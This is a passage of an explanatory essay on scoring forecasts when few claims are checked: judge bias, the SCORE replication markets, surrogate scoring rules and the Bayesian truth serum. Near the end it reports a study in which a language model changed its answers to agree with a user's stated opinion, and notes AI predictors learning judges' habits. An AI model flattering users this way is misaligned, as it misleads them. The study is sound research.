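Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. Lagerros and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The first person to forecast on most claims was also one of the best, and later forecasters could see the running average and may have stayed close to it. Or averaging two or three distributions may have made the estimate less confident. This last explanation would be the least impressive, because the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence so heavily that the group could have beaten a three-minute guess without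 learning any history.

After the main experiment, the organisers ran a modified version with online workers from Positly, who earned about $15 an hour, with $35 bonuses for the best three. This group also scored about −4. But its members put in less effort and used simpler distributions, and nobody had told them that Van Nostrand had written the claims and would judge whether they were true. With so few claims, the two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped during 80–90% of the experiment. Lagerros and colleagues call the project an "exploration" that tried several ideas at once, and regard none of its individual results as highly robust. They present it as evidence that forecasters can predict a researcher's conclusions, not as a measurement of how well they can do so.

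Lagerros and colleagues estimate that a forecast from the group of 19 cost 20% more per claim than asking Van Nostrand directly, without counting the organisers' own time. Per unit of cost, the group supplied about 72% as much information as she did, which implies roughly 87% as much per claim. At this price, random checks cannot save money. Forecasts on ten claims plus eight evaluations cost as much as 20 evaluations, twice the cost of having her evaluate all ten claims. The group did add capacity, since many forecasters can work at the same time and there is only one Van Nostrand.

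Suppose that 45 minutes of a researcher's time costs $75 and that an AI forecast costs $8, as FutureSearch's answer about colds did. If the researcher checks 2% of claims, the average cost is $9.50 per claim instead of $75. The saving is worthwhile only if the AI predicts the researcher well, and the 2019 experiment did not test this because it had no AI forecasters. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* (Mehta, 2026) provides some evidence from a grant-making contest in which 11 models forecast how a funding round would divide $1.5 million. The best model had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random predictions, though random prediction is an easy standard to beat.

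### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

The main objection to the method is that it rewards forecasters for predicting the evaluator's verdict, which may differ from the truth. If the evaluator makes mistakes that forecasters can anticipate, the best forecasters will reproduce them.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator judges 100 historical claims, each with a footnote to a respected scholar. Sixty are true and 40 are false. The evaluator accepts all the true claims but also accepts half of the false ones because of too much trust in footnotes. The table gives the average Brier reward for several forecasting methods when the sponsor scores them against the evaluator's verdicts and when it scores them against the truth.

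| What the forecaster knows and reports | Scored against verdicts | Scored against truth |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that 60% are true; reports 0.6 each time | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Knows only that the evaluator accepts 80%; reports 0.8 each time | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Knows which claims are true; reports 1 or 0 accordingly | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Knows every verdict in advance; reports 1 or 0 accordingly | 1.00 | 0.80 |

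A forecaster who knows the truth about every claim earns less than one who knows no history but has noticed how often the evaluator says yes. Checking more claims doesn't help, because the evaluator repeats the same error in every check. A sponsor who knew about this habit could correct for it or warn the evaluator, so the damage occurs when the forecasters have noticed it and the sponsor hasn't.

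This doubt applies to the 2019 results. The more successful group knew that it was predicting Van Nostrand's verdicts and could read her earlier reviews, whereas the online workers did not know who the judge was. The experiment therefore can't show whether the group did better because it knew more about history or because it knew more about her. Her consistency doesn't settle the matter, since a judge can make the same mistake consistently. The estimate of how much information the forecasters supplied assumes that her verdicts were unbiased.

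In the Ethereum contests, at least one entrant has openly forecast the jurors' habits. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, explains that the jurors' app fills in weights before they start and that most jurors probably change only a few. Anas therefore treats the pre-filled weights as the strongest evidence. If Anas is right about the jurors, a model can score well by repeating the app's default weights. *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes an AI model built to help jurors vote, which creates a similar risk, because if jurors defer to it, other models will do best by imitating it.

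The objection doesn't apply when the judge's opinion is itself the answer. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes a trial in which traders predicted how one man would rate 16 films, only five of which would be evaluated. The objection does apply to historical claims and forecasts about colds, because their answers don't depend on what the judge thinks.

### Better judges, panels and appeals

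Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta formalize the problem in *Deep Funding*. If a project's true share of the credit is w, and the jurors' expected error is b, a perfectly informed trader will buy or sell until the price is w + b. They propose choosing the jurors after trading, or hiding their identities until then, so that traders cannot know b. This should keep one juror's quirks out of the price. It won't keep out a bias that most potential jurors share, such as a preference for famous projects, because traders can predict it without knowing who the jurors are.

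Another reply, already in Gooen's proposal, is to spend more on each evaluation. Suppose that with ten times as much research, the evaluator in the example wrongly accepts a tenth of the false claims instead of half. A forecaster who knows and reports the truth then earns 0.96 instead of 0.80. But the sponsor can check fewer questions in the same time. Distinguishing the honest forecaster from the exaggerator in the previous section took 84 checked questions, or 336 hours at 4 hours each. That is enough time for only eight evaluations of 40 hours, too few to show which forecaster is better.

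More time may not improve the verdicts. The *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 Ethereum jurors and found that longer thinking did not improve their decisions, although comparing two projects in an app is very different from 40 hours of research. There is also a theoretical argument for shorter studies. A well-calibrated forecaster expects further research to leave the verdict unchanged on average, so deeper study adds noise to the scores without changing the best report. This is true if a short study differs from a long one only in being less informed. In the example, the short study is biased, and for a claim with a 0.6 chance of being true, the longer study lowers the best report from 0.8 to 0.64.

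Panels help when their members make different mistakes. If three evaluators each independently accept a false claim half the time, a majority will also accept it half the time, so a majority vote doesn't help. Requiring all three to agree would cut wrong acceptances to one in eight. But if all three trust the same footnotes, they will agree on the same wrong answer. In the jury analysis, agreement was 89% when the projects were very different and 63% when they were similar. This suggests that panels could average out a lot of noise in close cases, though agreement doesn't prove that a panel is right.

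Panels take up several moderators' time, so *Venire* (2024), a system for forum moderators, predicts how each moderator would rule and recommends a panel where they are likely to disagree. Dai suggested reviewing the comments that bettors disagree about, which saves effort in the same way. Both methods miss a mistake that all the moderators make, or that all the forecasters expect, because there is no disagreement to trigger a review.

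Appeals give someone a reason to object. Under Yeung and colleagues' plan, anyone who thinks a price is wrong can pay for a jury to evaluate the project, and in the film trial anyone could take a disputed result to a court of randomly selected jurors. A forecaster who reported the truth and lost money has a motive to appeal, but only if the next jury is likely to see the error. Forecasters who predicted the mistake will keep quiet because they profit from it. Yeung and colleagues would also use paid requests and volatile prices to choose which projects to evaluate, although their argument that traders will take every market seriously relies on choosing projects at random.

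Lagerros and colleagues considered asking each forecaster for two numbers, a prediction of Van Nostrand's verdict and its own belief. A forecaster that predicts her verdict accurately but disagrees with it may know something she doesn't. But only the prediction can be scored, so a strategic forecaster can state any belief without affecting its score.

None of these remedies shows how far verdicts are from the truth. David Gasquez complains in his notes *Deep Funding* that the Ethereum contests have no process for judging the weights once they are set. Lagerros and colleagues considered repeating their experiment on claims with known answers, without showing Van Nostrand the forecasters' comments, to measure how much the comments had influenced her. The same data would show how often forecasters make the same mistake as the judge.

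## Replication forecasts: 3,000 claims, about 5% to be tested

Repeating a study with new data is a more objective check than one researcher's opinion, but slower and far more expensive. In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that collected forecasts of whether about 3,000 social science findings would replicate and planned to test only a small share of them. The New York Times (2026) reports that Adam Russell, the official who proposed the programme, imagined a kind of credit score for science that would show which findings were solid enough to base a policy on.

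Earlier projects had shown that researchers can forecast replications fairly well when every study gets tested. Gordon (2019) pooled four of them, with 103 studies in all. Prediction markets called 73% of the results correctly and average survey answers called 66%. The markets' mean squared error was 0.192 and the surveys' was 0.205. (Squared error is 1 minus the Brier reward, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.)

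### Surveys first, then markets

Replication Markets, one of two teams that collected human forecasts for SCORE, used scoring rules and bets. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes its plan. The claims came from papers published in 60 journals between 2009 and 2018. Forecasters would make predictions on about 300 claims a month from mid-2019 to mid-2020, and replicators would later test about 5% of them. A replication would count as a success if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

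*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) sets out the rules in detail. Each round began with a week of surveys, in which participants gave probabilities for batches of ten claims. Two weeks of trading followed. Each trader received 300 points per round, plus a bonus of up to 30% for regular participation, and lost any points not invested by the close.

Even before any trading, the prices contained a forecast based on the original study's p-value, which measures how surprising its data would be if there were no real effect. Claims with a p-value of 0.001 or less opened at 0.8, those up to 0.01 opened at 0.4, and the rest opened at 0.3.

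Traders used a forfeit market like Hanson's audit lottery. Winning shares in tested claims paid one point each, and all shares in untested claims became worthless. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual scaling of payoffs by 1/ε. The organisers got nearly the same effect from the prize fund. They set aside about $900 for each claim to be tested, or $9,000 for a round with ten tests, and planned to divide the money in proportion to traders' points. If every claim has the same ε, multiplying all payoffs by 1/ε leaves each trader's share of the money unchanged.

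Dividing a fund in this way makes unpopular bets slightly more attractive than their odds suggest, because when a popular bet wins, many traders collect points and each point is worth less money. This distortion matters less when one fund covers ten claims.

The surveys had a separate prize fund of $160 per batch, split $80, $40, $20 and $20 among the top four forecasters. Prizes for rank can reward gambling, as in the election example earlier. Over ten rounds of 30 batches each, the survey prizes come to $48,000, compared with about $90,000 for the markets. The announcement *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) promised more than $100,000 in total.

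The team could pay market prizes only after the replications, which the pandemic delayed. It paid survey prizes every month because, as Liu and colleagues explain, participants might lose interest if they had to wait a year or more for any reward. The team therefore needed a way to score survey answers before it had any replication results.

### Whether the choice of claims was random

Neither the forecasters nor the team running the markets knew which claims replicators would test. Only the early stages of the selection used a stratified random sample, in which claims are drawn at random within groups such as journals, although Liu and colleagues describe the selection as a whole that way.

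According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the organisers drew 3,900 papers at random and then, in the programme's first phase, randomly drew 600 of these as candidates for replication. In the second phase, they added 900 candidates without another random draw. The organisers then had to find research teams with the right skills and enough time and money, and at this step, Tyner and colleagues write, "random sampling is lost". Of the 1,500 candidates, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the completed replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%.

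Forecasters could partly foresee which claims would be tested, since a short online experiment is easier to repeat than a study that followed families for twenty years. In the first five rounds, the survey included a question about whether each claim was more or less likely than average to be chosen for replication. Suppose that the online experiment has an 8% chance of being tested and the family study has a 1% chance. If both are equally mispriced, a trader can expect to earn eight times as much per point on the experiment, because the payoffs did not adjust for differences in ε between claims. This doesn't by itself make dishonesty profitable, but it gives a trader with only 300 points little reason to look at the family study.

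The check probability also changed partway through. In the first five rounds, shares paid out only if replicators collected new data. From the sixth round, they also paid out if replicators tested the claim on a similar existing dataset, such as the same economic indicator in later years. This gave claims based on public statistics a better chance of a payout.

### Scoring a survey before the results exist

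The monthly prizes used surrogate scoring rules. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), Liu and Chen adapted these rules from methods for training machine-learning models on mislabelled data. The method guesses the outcome from other people's reports, estimates how often such guesses are wrong, and corrects the score for those errors.

Let y be the true outcome and z the guess, or surrogate outcome. There are two error rates:

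e0 = P(z = 1 | y = 0), the chance that the surrogate is "yes" when the truth is "no"

e1 = P(z = 0 | y = 1), the chance that the surrogate is "no" when the truth is "yes"

If S is a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who reports r receives

[(1 − e0) · S(r, 1) − e1 · S(r, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1) if z = 1, and

[(1 − e1) · S(r, 0) − e0 · S(r, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1) if z = 0.

On average, this score equals the score the true outcome would have given. Suppose the truth is "yes". Then z is 1 with probability 1 − e1 and 0 with probability e1. In the weighted average of the two lines, the terms in S(r, 0) cancel, because −(1 − e1)e1 + e1(1 − e1) = 0. The coefficient of S(r, 1) is [(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1e0] / (1 − e0 − e1), which equals 1, so the average is S(r, 1). The same algebra gives S(r, 0) when the truth is "no".

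For example, let both error rates be 0.2 and let a forecaster report 0.7. The ordinary Brier reward would be 0.91 for "yes" and 0.51 for "no". The surrogate scores are

(0.8 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.51) / 0.6 = 1.043 if z = 1, and

(0.8 × 0.51 − 0.2 × 0.91) / 0.6 = 0.377 if z = 0.

If the claim is true, the forecaster gets the higher score 80% of the time, so its average score is 0.8 × 1.043 + 0.2 × 0.377 = 0.91. If the claim is false, the average is 0.51. Without the correction, a forecaster who believes 0.7 would do best to report 0.62, the probability that z will be 1.

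The correction makes the scores noisier. The gap between the two possible scores is 0.67 here, compared with 0.40 under the ordinary Brier reward. In general, the correction multiplies the gap by 1/(1 − e0 − e1), so if both error rates were 0.45, the gap would be ten times as large as under the ordinary reward.

Agreement between forecasters can reveal their error rates even when nobody knows any true outcomes. Suppose two people judge each claim independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. They will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of claims. Someone who sees 68% agreement can infer a 20% error rate if people are right more often than wrong. Without that condition, the error rate could also be 80%, which would produce the same agreement. If the two error rates differ and the share of true claims is unknown, the calculation needs comparisons among three people.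 Replication Markets used all participants' answers to all questions, and Liu and colleagues say the error in the estimates shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate.

### When forecasters share a mistake

Gordon and colleagues state that honesty is a dominant strategy under this method, but this depends on conditions that an ordinary scoring rule doesn't need. The surrogate must carry some information, because if everyone else answers at random, e0 + e1 equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. The estimated error rates must be right for the claim being scored. The surrogate's errors must also be independent of the forecaster's own evidence, given the true outcome.

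The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a forecaster thinks that z will be 1 with probability q. The best report is then

(q − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1).

If errors are independent, a forecaster who believes p expects z to be 1 with probability q = e0 + p(1 − e0 − e1), and the best report is p. But a forecaster who has noticed a flaw in a famous finding that most participants trust might give it a 0.3 chance of replicating and still expect z to be 1 with probability 0.8. If both error rates are 0.2, the best report is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1. Without the correction, it would be 0.8, so the correction makes the distortion worse here.

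Forecasters who all use the same shortcut cause a similar problem. The platform showed everyone the key statistics for each claim. If all participants had said "yes" to small p-values and "no" to large ones, they would have agreed perfectly and the estimated error rates would have been zero. Anyone who followed the p-value would then have scored well, whatever the replications later found.

Replication Markets built its surrogate, z, from the average report. If the average on a claim was 0.65, z was 1 with probability 0.65, and the team used the expected score over z instead of drawing it once. With error rates of 0.2, the highest-scoring report on that claim is (0.65 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.75. In effect, the method compares each forecaster with the crowd's average after moving that average away from 50%. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) describes a related method,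 proxy scoring, which puts a similarly adjusted average directly into a proper scoring rule. Participants couldn't see the average during the survey week, so they couldn't copy it, but they could try to guess it.

A preliminary survey in August 2019 gives one indication of how well the method identifies good forecasters. Gordon and colleagues asked 226 people what share of claims would replicate, overall and by field and period. The plain average for the overall rate was 49%. The average among the forecasters who did best on the Brier-based surrogate score was 31%. A version based on rank sums, which measures how well a forecaster orders the claims, gave 49%. The true rate was about half, so the people who scored best on the Brier version were much too pessimistic. The survey was a hard test for a method that needs many answers, because it had only twelve closely related questions and asked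 for percentages instead of yes or no. By the time the regular rounds began, the team had decided to use the rank version for payments, on theoretical grounds.

### What the replications found

Tyner and colleagues report that 49.3% of the 164 papers replicated, when papers with several tested claims count once each. Of the 274 individual claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Both replication rates use the same definition of success as the markets. Twelve other definitions gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so a replication settles a forecast less clearly than an election does.

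The forecasters' overall estimate of 49% was almost exactly right, but their expectations for individual fields were not. They expected economics to do best, at 58%, but it had the lowest rate of the six fields, at 42.5%. They put education joint last, at 42%, but it had the highest rate, at 63.1%. The sample included only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers, and the differences between fields were not statistically significant, so the reversal may be due to chance. The forecasters also expected newer papers to replicate more often, but the results showed no clear trend by year.

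On individual claims, human forecasters did about as well as in the earlier projects. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared forecasts from two teams with 37 high-powered replications. Replication Markets, which used bets, classified 73% correctly, and repliCATS, which used structured group discussion, classified 68% correctly, a difference of two claims. Both teams had an AUC of 0.76, meaning that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than one that didn't about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The New York Times reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a set of 132 replications.

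Surveys and markets seem to have performed similarly. Replication Markets submitted ten scores for each claim, some from the surveys, some from the markets and one from both, and their accuracy ranged only from 68% to 76%. The pre-registered plan in Gordon included a more direct test of surrogate scoring, which was to check whether the people with the best surrogate scores also had the lowest squared errors once replications came in. Overall accuracy doesn't test this, because a crowd can be accurate even when the method for ranking its members is poor. It also doesn't measure how much the traders added beyond the p-values reflected in the opening prices.

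The machines did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, tested three AI systems, including a prediction market whose traders were bots. The systems reproduced the general spread of human judgments modestly well but could not separate claims that replicated from those that didn't. This may be partly because their developers designed them to predict what human experts would say. A system can learn the judges' habits without learning much about the truth, as with forecasts of Van Nostrand's verdicts. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) cites the result as a reason for caution about earlier reports of success with machine predictions.

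### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications, opened the problem to outside teams in 2025. In its Predicting Replicability Challenge, teams received the results of past replications and scored each new claim from 0 to 1, using any automated method, including language models and agents. The Center has published results for all three rounds. The median AUCs come from the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

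| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with results | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams with squared error below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | not reported |

In the first round, every team would have done at least as well by answering 50% each time. The second round went much better, with about 78% of the claims that the systems rated in the top fifth replicating, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. Teams in this round could train on the answers from the first, which came from the same programme. According to the preprint, the best models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict these claims, depending on the comparison, but the median accuracy was only 63%.

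The third round used claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and almost half the teams again scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The systems could still tell stronger claims from weaker ones: 61% of the claims they rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But they were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected a replication rate close to the earlier rounds'. This can explain only part of the decline. Raising otherwise well-calibrated forecasts by nine percentage points adds 0.09², or about 0.008, to the squared error, which is enough to move a system from 0.245 to 0.253 but not to cause a very poor score. With 41 claims, chance also played a large part.

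The squared-error figures somewhat overstate the systems' accuracy, because they show each team's best model, chosen after the results were known. Teams in the first round could submit up to three sets of scores. Before the third round, the Center for Open Science said that automated forecasts would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a practical way of assessing research. That threshold is close to the 0.192 that human markets scored in the four earlier projects.

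The challenge does not test how AI systems behave when checks are rare. Replicators had results for 41 of the 46 claims in the third round, so a team could expect a score on nearly every answer.

### The claims that nobody tested

SCORE's human forecasts were useful on the claims that replicators tested, but this is limited evidence about the thousands they didn't test. If the 37 replications had been a random sample, the 73% accuracy of Replication Markets would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. That would be enough to conclude that the forecasts on the untested claims were better than guessing, but not by how much.

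Since the sample was not random, the margin of error doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Some of the bias is easy to estimate. Suppose forecasters were right about 80% of psychology claims and 65% of all others. Psychology made up 35% of completed replications and 24% of the original sample, so accuracy would be about 70% on the completed replications and 69% on the original sample. An imbalance between fields therefore matters little unless accuracy varies enormously between them.

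Differences within a field could matter more, and nobody can correct for them without data. Forecasters may find cheap experiments easier to judge than studies that took years, perhaps because they have seen more replications of cheap experiments. Forecasters also had less reason to work on claims that looked impossible to repeat. Both effects would make the forecasts less accurate on the untested claims than on the tested ones. The third round of the challenge shows how much performance can change between two sets of claims, although its systems were automated and its claims came from another project.

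A future programme could avoid much of this problem by first finding research teams willing to replicate, say, 500 of the claims, and then choosing 150 of those at random. The results would support conclusions about all 500, and forecasters could not gain by guessing which would be tested. Claims that no team could test would still have no chance of a check, so the programme would have to report its forecasts on them separately and state that their accuracy is unknown.

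## Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

Some of SCORE's claims had no chance of being tested, and questions about opinions or private behaviour often have no outside answer. But a sponsor can always see how other people answered the same question, so it can score predictions of those answers. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published a method based on this, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

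### The formula

For each possible answer k, let x_k be the share of people who give it, and let g_k be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A person who gives answer a and predicts a share q_k for each answer receives

ln(x_a / g_a) + α · Σ_k x_k · ln(q_k / x_k).

The first term is the information score, which depends on the person's answer. The second is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The sponsor chooses the weight α, which must be positive.

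Suppose everyone predicts that 20% will answer "yes", but 30% do. The information score is ln(0.30/0.20) = ln(1.5) = 0.405 for "yes" and ln(0.70/0.80) = ln(0.875) = −0.134 for "no". With α = 1, each person's prediction score is 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.7) = −0.028. The totals are therefore 0.377 for "yes" and −0.162 for "no", even though most people answered "no". With α = 1, the group's scores always add up to zero.

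### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The prediction score is a logarithmic score for a person's forecast of the share of the group that will give each answer, which the sponsor will observe. In a large group, one person's answer hardly affects these shares, so people do best by predicting the shares they expect.

To understand the information score, suppose everyone initially believes that the share of people who hold the "yes" opinion is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Each person then learns only their own opinion and treats it as one random draw from the group.

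By Bayes' rule, someone with the "yes" opinion gives the 30% possibility a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, and expects 25% of the group to say "yes". Someone with the "no" opinion gives it 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) = 43.75%, and expects 18.75%. People who hold an opinion therefore expect it to be more common than others do. They also expect the others' lower predictions to pull down the group's average prediction, so that their own answer will be more common than that average.

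The table shows the information scores if everyone else answers and predicts honestly.

| Answer given | Score if the true share is 30% | Score if it is 10% | Average expected by a "yes" person | Average expected by a "no" person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.384 | −0.657 | 0.123 | −0.202 |
| "No" | −0.125 | 0.110 | −0.066 | 0.007 |

The scores in the table depend on the others being honest. If they are, both kinds of people do best to answer honestly too, so honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

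The same argument works for other numbers because the information score is a logarithmic score in another form. Suppose a "no" person gives a probability of 43.75% to the possibility that the true "yes" share is 30%. Learning that one more member of the group held the "yes" opinion would raise that probability to 70%, which is 1.6 times as high. The ratio of the true share to this person's prediction is also 1.6 (0.30/0.1875), as Bayes' rule guarantees. The information score is therefore the average, over the whole group, of how much an answer would raise the logarithm of the probability that each member gives to the true share. Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, people do best by giving the answer that would lead others to the right conclusion from their combined evidence, which is the honest answer.

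### When the assumptions fail

The argument needs a common prior, and real groups may not have one. Suppose someone with the "no" opinion comes from a town where "yes" is widespread, and so initially thought it 80% likely that the true share of "yes" was 30%. Their own opinion lowers this only to 76%. With the scores in the table, anyone who thinks a 30% share is more than about 60% likely does best to answer "yes", so this person gains by lying. The sponsor cannot detect the lie, because the answer looks like any other "yes".

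Everyone must also have the same kind of evidence. Suppose a "no" person sees a leaked poll whose result is twice as likely when the true share is 30%. Their probability for that share rises from 44% to 61%, and answering "yes" then has a slightly higher expected score. Their opinion hasn't changed, but they now know something about other people's opinions that the others don't.

The group must also be large, and nobody can say in general how large. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014, a corrected version of a 2012 paper) gives an example with three people. The share of "yes" opinions is 80% with probability 0.7 and 10% with probability 0.3, so a person whose opinion is "yes" believes each of the others has a 76% chance of agreeing. Prelec's formula for finite groups compares a person with each other member in turn, using the answers of the remaining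 members. It adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to avoid zeros.

With three people, only one real answer remains in each comparison, so the measured share of "yes" can only be one third or two thirds. Even if the remaining person says "yes", the measured share of 67% is below the 76% that this person predicted, which makes "yes" look surprisingly rare. Someone whose honest answer is "yes" expects a total score of −0.45 for telling the truth and 0.30 for lying. The group size needed for honesty to score higher depends on the prior, which the sponsor doesn't know.

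### A version for small groups

The robust Bayesian truth serum that Witkowski and Parkes propose works for any group of three or more, but only for questions with two answers. It asks for the same two reports, an answer and a prediction. To score Ann, the sponsor uses Bob's prediction and Carol's answer:

1. Start with Bob's prediction of the share of "yes" answers.
2. Move it up if Ann answered "yes" and down if she answered "no". The distance is the same in both directions, and is the largest that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The result is Ann's shadow prediction.
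3. Treat the shadow prediction as a forecast of whether Carol answered "yes", and give Ann its Brier reward.
4. Add the Brier reward for Ann's own prediction, scored against Carol's answer in the same way.

Suppose Ann holds the "yes" opinion in the example above and Bob holds "no". Bob predicts 0.339, so the shadow prediction is 0.678 if Ann says "yes" and 0 if she says "no". If Ann knew Bob's opinion as well as her own, she would give Carol a 0.664 chance of saying "yes", so the honest answer produces a much better forecast. If Bob instead holds "yes", he predicts 0.764, and the shadow prediction is 1 if Ann says "yes" and 0.528 if she says "no". Ann would then give Carol a 0.795 chance of saying "yes", which is closer to the honest answer's shadow prediction of 1. Averaged over both cases, Ann expects 0.79 from step 3 if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies.

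The proof relies on the fact that, under the Brier reward but not the logarithmic score, whichever of two forecasts is closer to Ann's belief always has the higher expected score. A "yes" opinion moves her belief above Bob's prediction, and a "no" opinion moves it below. Since the two shadow predictions are equally far from Bob's prediction, the one produced by an honest report is always closer to her belief.

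The total score lies between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money. The method still assumes a common prior, and Witkowski and Parkes acknowledge that it has equilibria besides the honest one.

### Experiments with people

The best-known application is a survey of psychologists about questionable research practices, reported in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012). The researchers emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. The survey asked whether they had engaged in each of ten practices, what share of other psychologists had, and what share of those would admit it. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not pay respondents for their scores. Instead, they told one group that a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice would depend on how truthful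 the respondent's answers were, and linked to Prelec's article without explaining the formula. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

| Practice | Admitted, control | Admitted, serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
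| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only two of the ten differences, those for unexpected findings and early stopping, were significant after correction for the number of tests. Excluding falsification, the average admission rate was 36.6% with the serum and 33.0% without it. The increase tended to be larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if the serum overcame embarrassment, but this pattern was weaker when falsification was excluded.

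John and colleagues assume that higher admission rates are more accurate, because few people would confess to something shameful they hadn't done. The assumption is reasonable, but the survey can't confirm it. The survey also can't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of asking people to be truthful.

Coin flips avoid the first problem, because honest reports should be about half tails. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017), online workers flipped a coin five times in private and earned one cent for each head they reported. In the control group of 2,032 people, 43% of reported flips were tails. Another 1,822 people read that an algorithm from MIT would measure their truthfulness and that the top third would earn an extra 50 cents. They reported 47% tails, which closed more than half of the gap to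 50%. Higher pay without the algorithm did not make people more honest.

This result is weak evidence for the serum, because the formula gives people no incentive to report a coin flip honestly. Everyone knows that coins land tails half the time, so someone who gets tails learns nothing about other people's flips. If everyone else is honest and predicts 50%, both answers get an information score of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the extra cent makes "heads" the better report. If people underestimate how many others will lie, "heads" will be more common than predicted, and the information score will reward the lie.

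The improvement therefore probably came from the announcement. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may explain it, and that the threat of an angry god might work as well. In a second experiment with dice, some participants saw the current information score next to each option. Their reported rolls did not differ significantly from those of people who had only read the announcement, although their five-roll totals were somewhat closer to what honest reporting would produce.

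If the announcement is what matters, its effect may depend on what people think the researchers want to hear. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". They expected the serum to raise agreement because they thought people hide such views. Instead, agreement averaged 25.0 in the control group and about 23 in the two serum groups, on a scale from 10 to 50. Paying half of the bonuses partway through, to show that the money was real, made no difference.

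Neville and Williams suggest that people who knew researchers would scrutinise their answers may have tried harder to look good. They also consider that some answers in the serum groups may have been more honest. For instance, a young and educated sample may not be ashamed to say that younger people are more productive, so people who thought harder about that statement might have agreed less. The true answers are unknown, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Neville and Williams report that another study with a design fixed in advance, Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, had already failed to reproduce an earlier positive result.

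In all these studies the researchers described the serum as a truth-detecting algorithm and did not explain how it worked. People who don't know the formula can't work out that honesty maximises their score, so the experiments do not test Prelec's equilibrium. Explaining the method might not help much, because it is complicated. *Eliciting health beliefs* (2026) points out that predicting everyone else's answers also adds mental effort.

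### Training a language model with the serum

A language model in training doesn't need to understand the formula, because training reinforces whatever scores well. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. They believe they were the first to use it as a training reward.

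They trained the model on true/false questions, each preceded by a user's opinion. For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The researchers scored the 64 responses against one another with Prelec's formula, without using the correct answers, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

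On 100 test questions, the main model (SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters) changed its answer in response to the user's opinion 23% of the time before training with the serum and 4% after. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training the same model on correct answers instead reduced changed answers to 5% and raised accuracy to 97%. A simpler method that also used correct answers reduced changed answers to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation, so the serum makes sense mainly where correct answers are scarce.

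The effect was much weaker in other models. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models showed no significant change on this test. A Phi-3 model improved significantly with one of two sets of instructions, but only in a version that the researchers picked by hand using the correct answers. On a second test, with five rounds of pressure, three of the five models held their position significantly longer after training. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

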